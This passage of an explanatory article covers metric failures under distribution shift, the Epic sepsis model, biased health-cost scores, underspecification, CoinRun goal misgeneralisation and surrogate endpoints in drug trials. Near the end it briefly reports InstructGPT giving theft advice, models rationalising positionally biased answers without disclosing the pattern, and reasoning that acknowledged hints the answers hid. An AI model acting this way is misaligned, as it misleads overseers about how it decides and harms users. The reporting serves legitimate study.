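| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects whose position the model estimates | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
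| Wildlife photos from automatic cameras | Photos from cameras in other places | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others | 66 and 63 |

Training a model longer, giving it more of the same data or changing its settings moved it along the line but not away from it. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern with a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a test in which language models answer questions about a passage of text.

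The ranking of models was nearly stable in these cases, but the level of accuracy was not. Most models did worse on the new pictures, and the line relating old accuracy to new accuracy was different for each new test set. Someone who knows only the old accuracy can predict fairly well which of two models will do better on the new pictures, but must test a few models on them to predict how accurate either will be.

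Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model in which such lines appear. Picture the two classes as round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. In the new context, the distance between their centres changes by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy),

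with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and one with 99% drops to about 94.8%. The result requires the direction of the shift to have nothing to do with the classifier. If an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models, the line can disappear, so an orderly plot from ordinary photographs is no evidence about inputs that somebody has designed to cause mistakes.

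The line also failed to predict accuracy on new data when there was no adversary. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, models have to recognise breast cancer in samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. That hospital stains and photographs its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Premise 3 failed as well, because models with equal scores on the familiar hospitals behaved very differently.

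Another exception was random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photos, where R² was only 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photos, R² rose to 0.93. The mathematical model predicts this difference, but it would be hard to tell from the pictures alone that fog would preserve the ranking and plain noise would not.

Pretraining can also change which line a model follows. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, but on the wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line from the other models. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 photos without training on them also departed from the usual line, losing less accuracy than it predicted. A line fitted to one family of models may therefore be wrong for a model that was trained differently.

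The R² values also need careful interpretation because they were calculated across models ranging from poor to excellent, and a wide range tends to raise R². A buyer usually chooses among a few products with similar scores, where small departures from the line can change their ranking.

### When noisy labels turn the line round

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation can become negative when models memorise wrong training labels and the inputs contain features that are irrelevant to the task and change in the new context. Models with better scores on familiar data then do worse on new data.

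A model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the example, which the researchers call *nuisance features*, because the relevant features point to the right label. Nuisance features do little harm on familiar data, but they can outweigh the relevant ones if a new context shifts them in an unlucky direction.

The researchers first tested this on handwritten digits, with a network that had to decide whether a digit was below five. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained the network until it made no mistakes on its training data. The new test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Across training runs, accuracy on the old and new data rose together when few labels were flipped, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

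Sanyal and colleagues ran a larger experiment on satellite images from the same source as those in the table above. They linked the region of the world to the type of object in the picture, corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 models. The correlation was negative among the models that had memorised the noisy labels. It was positive when the labels were clean, even though the misleading link to the region was still there. It was also positive, though weaker, among models that had seen noisy labels but had not memorised them all, for instance because training stopped early.

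The paper also proves a result for classifiers that add up weighted features. Suppose that the classifier uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size, that the shift pushes against those weights with an average strength γ, and that each feature's shift varies randomly with spread σ. Let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any example on the positive side, and suppose that C is no more than kτγ. Then the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with a probability of at least

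1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

With C set to 5 and the other quantities except k set to 1, this is at least 71% for a classifier that uses 10 nuisance features and at least 99.6% for one that uses 20. More training data can lower accuracy on shifted data, because a larger set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data whenever the labels were noisy.

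A corruption rate of 0.5 is far more than most developers would knowingly accept, and the effect also requires a shift in roughly the wrong direction. In the simulation, the correlation became positive again as the shift turned away from that direction. The experiments therefore do not cast much doubt on the lines that Miller and colleagues found. Before relying on such a line, an evaluator can check how many of the training labels are wrong and whether the model has memorised them. Developers who collect labelled data automatically from the web often do not know how many labels are wrong.

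### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, sells a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later used the program.

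In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers measured its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan.

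Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. When set to raise an alarm at a score of 6 or more, the program flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis. Doctors had often already started treatment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the program flagged 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Prevalence partly explains the low share of correct alarms, as with the detector above, but it can't explain the drop in AUC. Under a pure label shift, the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with sepsis and among those without it, so the AUC doesn't change however rare sepsis becomes.

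In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the shortfall to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, though billing habits vary, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

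This case is at least as much a failure of premise 1 as a failure to transfer to a new hospital, though people often cite it as an example of the latter. Epic's metric may not have tracked timely detection even at the three health systems where Epic developed the program.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

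In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis at all four.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
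|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at all four sites, but its performance varied between them. If Michigan had copied Emory's alarm threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than the intended 60% of cases. Label shift alone would not explain these differences, since MetroHealth had much less sepsis than Michigan but a larger share of correct alarms. The researchers think the program recognises sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, which would favour Emory and MetroHealth.

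The program's measured performance also depends on what counts as a correct alarm. At Michigan, about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis at some point during their stay. But a nurse would have had to respond to 69 alarms for each patient found who would develop sepsis within four hours.

All four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own records, so the study cannot show how well it would work without that adjustment, or how much of its advantage over the first version comes from the adjustment. The alarms may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis relies on, which would make the program look more accurate, although sepsis rates did not change after its introduction. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died, the outcome hospitals care about.

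### Health cost and health need

The Michigan researchers compared one hospital with others. The relation between a metric and an outcome can also differ between two groups of patients in the same hospital, and a test on all the patients together may not show the difference.

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. To decide who qualifies, many use commercial software that scores patients by their expected health-care costs. Cost is a convenient proxy for illness because insurers record it for everyone and sick people generally cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this type. Outsiders can seldom study such software in detail, but these researchers had data from a live system and could compare its risk scores with signs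 of how ill patients were.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients who received the same score from the software. The software predicted costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

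A proxy that works well within each group can still fail when people from different groups are compared. Suppose that a hospital spends $3,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in one group and $2,000 on patients in another, and gives extra help to every patient whose care costs at least $12,000 a year. Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, while those in the second must have six. Cost ranks patients perfectly by need within each group, but applying the same threshold to everyone also compares patients across groups, where cost is not a reliable measure of need.

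This is a concept shift between two populations, because P(need | cost) is different for each. Both populations were in the data from the start, so a test on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, as with Amazon's résumé tool. More data of the same kind would not have helped either, because the software would only have become better at predicting unequal spending. To find the problem, someone had to measure illness separately from cost and compare how ill the two groups were at equal scores.

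The remedy was likewise to change the target. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped relying on predictions of cost alone. But records of illness are also a proxy for need, because a patient who rarely gets to see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file as well as lower costs. A hospital that switches to counting diagnoses would still have to check whether the same count reflects the same need in both groups.

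## Different learned behaviours that score the same

Premise 3 failed for the tissue-image models, which scored similarly on images from familiar hospitals but very differently on images from a new one. The models had learned different things from the same images before they were tested on the new hospital, but their scores on familiar hospitals did not show this.

### Underspecification

A large neural network often has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the examples about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes chance details of training such as the parameters'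 starting values.

In a standard model of an epidemic, different parameter values can fit the same early data but predict very different peaks. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts reveal only this difference. If the rate is 0.1, β = 0.3 with D = 5 fits the data, and so does β = 0.15 with D = 20. The model predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second. More counts from the same early weeks would not show which pair is correct, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

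Amazon's résumé tool had a different problem, because copying the bias in past hiring helped a model predict past hiring. Any model that scored well would probably have copied it. In an underspecified task, by contrast, a model that behaves well in use can score as highly as the others, but training does not favour it. Developers can then add a requirement that rules out the models that behave badly without lowering accuracy on held-out data.

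### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed or another minor detail, and checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran each copy on *stress tests*, which are inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

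| Task | Copies | Held-out score | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, standard network | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photos: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Recognising objects, larger network with more pretraining | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photos with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
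| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics for jobs: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics for jobs: 0.26 to 0.51 |

For the sentence task, the researchers compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many jobs and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of workers in each job who are women. Some copies of the model relied heavily on the stereotype and others much less, but their accuracy was almost the same.

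Among the image models, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted photos was indistinguishable from zero. If the aim is to recognise pixelated photos, picking the copy with the best held-out score from the fifty would therefore be little better than picking one at random. This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because those covered a much wider range of models.

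The seed explains only a small part of the accuracy lost on pixelated photos. All fifty copies of the standard network did badly on them, and no seed is likely to bring that network up to the larger network's average of 55.5%. Some of the spread in other tests may be noise. The scores of ten copies of a model that recognises skin conditions varied more within particular skin types than overall, but for most of those types, the small number of pictures could explain the variation. Held-out accuracy also partly predicted some stress scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 on sentences with spelling errors. Changing the seed is a very mild change, though, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that other routine choices would expose many more models with tied scores.

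Researchers trained 15 versions of a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and the versions scored about the same on ordinary held-out records. Hospitals schedule blood tests partly for practical reasons, so their timing contains clues that a new staff rota could change. When the researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the versions did worse and their scores spread out. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each reversed many of their decisions after these changes, mostly at different points in the records. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary records, so predicting the injury did not require that clue.

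Random seeds find only the ties that training happens to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search for ties on purpose by training several models together and penalising any two that rely on the same features. A model's *input gradient* g shows which small changes to an input would change the output most. For two models, the penalty is

cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁·g₂)² / [(g₁·g₁)(g₂·g₂)],

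which is 1 if both respond to the same changes and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. A second penalty discourages the models from responding to changes that would not occur in natural pictures. Three models trained in this way to answer questions about photos gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that a held-out score cannot identify the best model for a new context without further assumptions. Someone has to supply data from that context, or knowledge about which features matter.

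### The coin at the end of the level

Models that score the same can also differ in what they seem to be trying to achieve. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system trained on a correct objective stays competent in a new context but pursues a different goal, one that coincided with the objective during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right.

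The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. It learned to reach the coin reliably.
2. They moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, and tested the agent without further training. It dodged the obstacles as before, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.
3. To find out how many coins an agent would hit by accident, they measured how often it would touch a coin that it could not see.
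4. They trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main *CoinRun* test on 50,000 levels, with somewhat different scoring. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A character that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. Most of the agent's successes are therefore weak evidence that it was heading for the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

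Shah, Varma and colleagues also replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They averaged over ten training runs and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than their coin-blind comparison did, so the coin may have slightly influenced the agent's behaviour.

The 100,000 training levels varied, but not in the position of the coin. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in a test level. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, and widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. The amount of variety needed evidently depends on the task, and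 designers first have to realise which feature to vary.

Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody had set out to create. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, so the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Following the wrong partner was worse because the agent could still navigate well enough to collect many penalties. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their other examples to fail, so these give little idea of how common the problem is.

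### A correct reward and a wrong one

The boat in CoastRunners and the agent in CoinRun both did something their designers did not want. The boat's reward was wrong, and a better one could have fixed this. CoinRun's reward was right in every level, including the test levels, but in the training levels reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event. No improvement to the reward could have separated them, so the designers needed training levels with the coin somewhere else.

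Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong reward still receives a high reward while misbehaving, whereas an agent that misgeneralises receives a low one. An operator who can still calculate the reward after release would therefore see it drop in a case like CoinRun, but not in one like CoastRunners.

The cause of a failure can be hard to establish. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that most of its training questions were innocuous, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" led to the same responses. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the objective was wrong. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct. *Superintelligent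 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in the same system.

### Whether the agent has a goal

One objection is that saying the agent has a "goal" goes beyond what anyone observed. The agent ran to the right, and an observer can describe this as wanting to move right, reach the end of the level or touch a tall wall.

Langosco and colleagues tested two of these descriptions by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It carried on to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin,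 so it is awkward to describe the agent as having a single goal.

Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs if a system could do the intended task in the new context after a little tuning, but its actual behaviour there fits some other task. This definition avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require the system to have desires or an inner representation of a goal. We can also predict, without mentioning goals, that an agent that has only ever found coins at the right-hand end will run past coins that lie elsewhere.

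Some predictions depend on how a system chooses its actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using learned models of how the world works and what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model could make the outcome worse, because the policy would pursue the wrong result more competently. The CoinRun results are not evidence that an agent works this way, so to support such a prediction, researchers would have to examine how the particular system chooses its actions.

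### Language models

A few examples in a language model's prompt can also fit more than one rule equally well. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. In each, the computer asked for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. When the researchers asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you don't know" and the rule "ask something before you answer". Gopher asked its question even though the prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all variables were known.

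*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to CoinRun. In its biased training set, the right answer was the one labelled A, so rewarding A was correct for those questions. The models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on data unlike the training set. The paper cites a similar 2023 result, in which researchers reordered the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern.

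A model's explanation may therefore not reveal which rule it has learned. The same paper cites Young (2026), who gave misleading hints to models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint but its answer did not.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralisation with *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave much more widely. The comparison is imperfect because the narrow training data often consist of bad behaviour, such as harmful advice, so the objective was already wrong. The paper also mentions a closer parallel, a 2023 finding that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

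### Separating the candidates

If developers cannot vary everything in training, they can try to find the candidate goals that score the same and ask a person to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places, without any reward. Their algorithm then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each and chose the coin. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. Several of the researchers worked at Aligned AI, which owns the algorithm, and they tested it only on this game.

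*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to make its largest *regret* in any level as small as possible. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. Training normally maximises average reward, so a few levels where the candidates score differently carry little weight. Under minimax regret, a level where the policy runs past the coin matters however rare it is.

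To show that low scores came from goal misgeneralisation and not from incompetence, the paper also scored each policy on the proxy goal, which was not used in training. In one game, a mouse earns rewards for opening chests and needs a key for each. The levels that distinguish the goal of opening chests from the goal of collecting keys have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. The paper found that the policies could still gather keys in the levels where they earned little reward.

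## Metrics that predict an outcome without controlling it

Moving the coin showed researchers what the CoinRun agent had learned. They could not have discovered this by watching it play ordinary levels, however long they watched. Premise 4, that changing the metric changes the outcome, also needs evidence from interventions. A metric can predict an outcome very well when nobody intervenes and still be a useless or harmful target, like the brake lights that predicted short commutes.

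A medical trial that waits for patients to recover or die can take years, so researchers often measure something earlier or cheaper instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*, or surrogate. Regulators approve some drugs based on a surrogate, and *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two US approvals with different results. The Food and Drug Administration approved Jardiance for diabetes because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain. According to the paper, later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

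### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some people's hearts produce extra, early beats, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), CAST recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. All first tried one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients were then randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo. CAST is an unusually clean test of premise 4 because the treatment had already improved the surrogate in everyone who was randomised.

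These were the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. The final count comes from Journal Watch (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

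The final count amounts to about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989. The drugs had increased the kind of death that doctors prescribed them to prevent, so the harm was not just an unrelated side effect cancelling out a benefit.

Doctors had read the earlier data correctly, since patients with more extra heartbeats did die more often. But even a very large study of untreated patients could not have revealed the harm, because it occurred only in people who took the drugs.

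The 1989 report left open whether its results applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended them, without direct evidence, to several heart conditions that CAST had not studied. Extending a finding of harm to new kinds of patient requires evidence, just as extending a finding of benefit does.

### Prentice's criterion

A few months before the CAST report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the true outcome. In practice, researchers check whether the outcome Y is independent of the treatment T once they know the surrogate S:

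P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

If a doctor knows the value of a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had should not change the forecast of the outcome. In CAST, this would mean that patients with equally few extra beats were equally likely to die, whether or not a drug had suppressed the beats.

Few measurements can meet the criterion, because it requires a treatment's whole effect on survival to run through the surrogate, and most drugs affect the body in several ways. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes treatments that meet this requirement from those where only part of the effect runs through the surrogate, and from those that affect the surrogate and survival separately.

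It is also hard to establish that a measurement meets the criterion. Researchers need a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, but with those data they no longer need the surrogate to judge that treatment. They want to use it for the next treatment, and the result may not carry over. A trial with too few patients may also fail to detect a remaining difference between the arms. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the practical criteria match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead.

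A surrogate endpoint may meet the criteria without producing the benefit. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the statistical model behind the criteria leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting everyone's surrogate to that value in an experiment.

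The criterion also concerns averages. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which it holds exactly. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by three percentage points. Yet the treatment harms 23.5% of people, and so must benefit about 26.5%. This can happen because the treatment also affects the outcome directly, helping some people and harming others. The researchers compare this to warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes fatal bleeding in some patients. A health service that cares only about the average outcome could rely on such a surrogate, but a patient deciding whether to take the treatment could not.

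### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk of this. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, rather than through the surrogate? Might something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate?

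The direct effect is the simplest. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and let higher values of S and Y be better. Suppose that the treatment adds 1 to the surrogate, that each point of the surrogate adds 2 to the outcome, and that the treatment also does direct damage worth 3 points. With S₀ for the surrogate a patient would have without treatment,

S = S₀ + T,
Y = 2S − 3T.

Treatment changes the outcome by 2 − 3 = −1, so every treated patient is worse off. The surrogate and the outcome still correlate perfectly within each arm. If half the patients receive the treatment and S₀ has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation over the whole trial is 0.93. This correlation comes almost entirely from pre-existing differences between patients, much as traffic conditions produced the high correlation between speed and punctuality over the nine test runs.

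Confounding can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose now that the treatment has no direct effect, but that patients differ in some hidden quality U, such as the strength of the heart muscle, and that

S = U + T,
Y = 3U − S.

In untreated patients S equals U, so Y = 2S, as before. The treatment raises S by 1 and does not change U, so Y falls by 1. Among treated patients Y = 2S − 3, also as before. Measuring both S and Y in a trial would not distinguish the two cases, although they call for different research. A new drug that raised S by 1 and had no other direct effect would raise Y by 2 if the original treatment's harm came from direct damage, but would lower Y by 1 if the cause was confounding.

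*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an earlier example about drugs for irregular heartbeats to illustrate effects on different people. The probabilities are invented, not taken from CAST. In the example, the drug acts only through the surrogate, and patients belong to two groups that nobody can tell apart.

| Share of patients | Chance of a normal rhythm, without → with the drug | Chance of a good outcome, irregular → normal rhythm |
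|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% → 79% | 0% → 98% |
| 70% | 2% → 99% | 98% → 99% |

On average, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm by 62.2 percentage points, and a normal rhythm raises the chance of a good outcome by 30.1 points. Multiplying the two suggests that the drug improves the chance of a good outcome by about 19 points. It actually lowers it by 4.9 points:

0.3 × (−0.19 × 0.98) + 0.7 × (0.97 × 0.01) = −0.049.

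The drug improves the rhythm of people who would have been fine anyway and disturbs the rhythm of people whose outcome depends on it. Yin and colleagues attribute the paradox to a hidden difference between patients that affects both their rhythm and their outcome. Without that difference, multiplying the two averages would give the correct answer.

Knowing that a surrogate has a beneficial effect on the outcome is therefore not enough, so Yin and colleagues worked out how large that effect must be. When the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no measurements and the treatment has no direct effect, the paradox is impossible if the average effect of the surrogate on the outcome is greater than the smaller of

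P(S = 0 | new) + P(S = 1, Y = 1 | old) and
2P(S = 1, Y = 1 | old) + P(S = 0, Y = 0 | old),

where "old" and "new" are the treatments. In the example, these come to 0.37 and 0.62. The surrogate's effect is only 0.30, so the data cannot rule out the paradox. Below the threshold, some populations with the paradox would produce exactly the same data, and no cleverer analysis of those data could exclude it.

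### How far the relation can change between studies

Usually an old study, A, has measured the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study, B, has measured only the surrogate. Write μ_Kg(s) for the expected outcome of patients with surrogate s in study K and arm g, where g is 1 for treatment and 0 for control. To estimate the effect on the outcome in B, researchers commonly make a *transport assumption*:

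μ_Ag(s) = μ_Bg(s) for both arms and every value of s.

They can then predict each patient's outcome in B from the curve for the same arm in A, and estimate the treatment effect by subtracting the control arm's average prediction from the treated arm's. The surrogate's distribution may differ between the studies, but the assumption fails if the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome differs in either arm (concept shift).

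This is a weaker requirement than Prentice's criterion, because the two curves may differ. In the direct-effect example, the curves are 2s for control patients and 2s − 3 for treated ones. If B tests the same drug at the same dose, the method correctly predicts a loss of 1 point. If B instead doubles the dose, the surrogate rises by 2 points and the damage doubles to 6. The curves from A then predict a gain of 1 point, but patients lose 2.

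Hsiao and colleagues ask how different the curves in B would have to be before an apparent benefit turned into harm. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the two curves from study A.
2. Add a random smooth deviation to each. One setting, σ², controls how far the new curves typically stray from the old ones, and another, θ, how gradually the deviation varies with s.
3. Calculate the effect on the outcome in B from the altered curves and the surrogates that B measured.
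4. Repeat this several hundred times.

The *resilience probability* is the share of these simulated effects that are harmful, so a lower value is better, despite the name. The *resilience bound* is the value that only a small share α of the simulated effects fall below. The *resilience set* contains every combination of settings for which this bound is at least zero.

The researchers applied the procedure to two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Study A measured both in 830 patients, while Study B measured only cell counts, in 352 patients. With σ² at 1.25 and θ at 2, the resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound, for α = 0.10, was 0.41. The simulated effects follow a bell curve in this version of the method, so these two figures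 imply a mean of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The standard deviation would have to be roughly 1.7 times as large for one simulated effect in ten to be harmful. With σ² and θ both at 5, the bound was negative.

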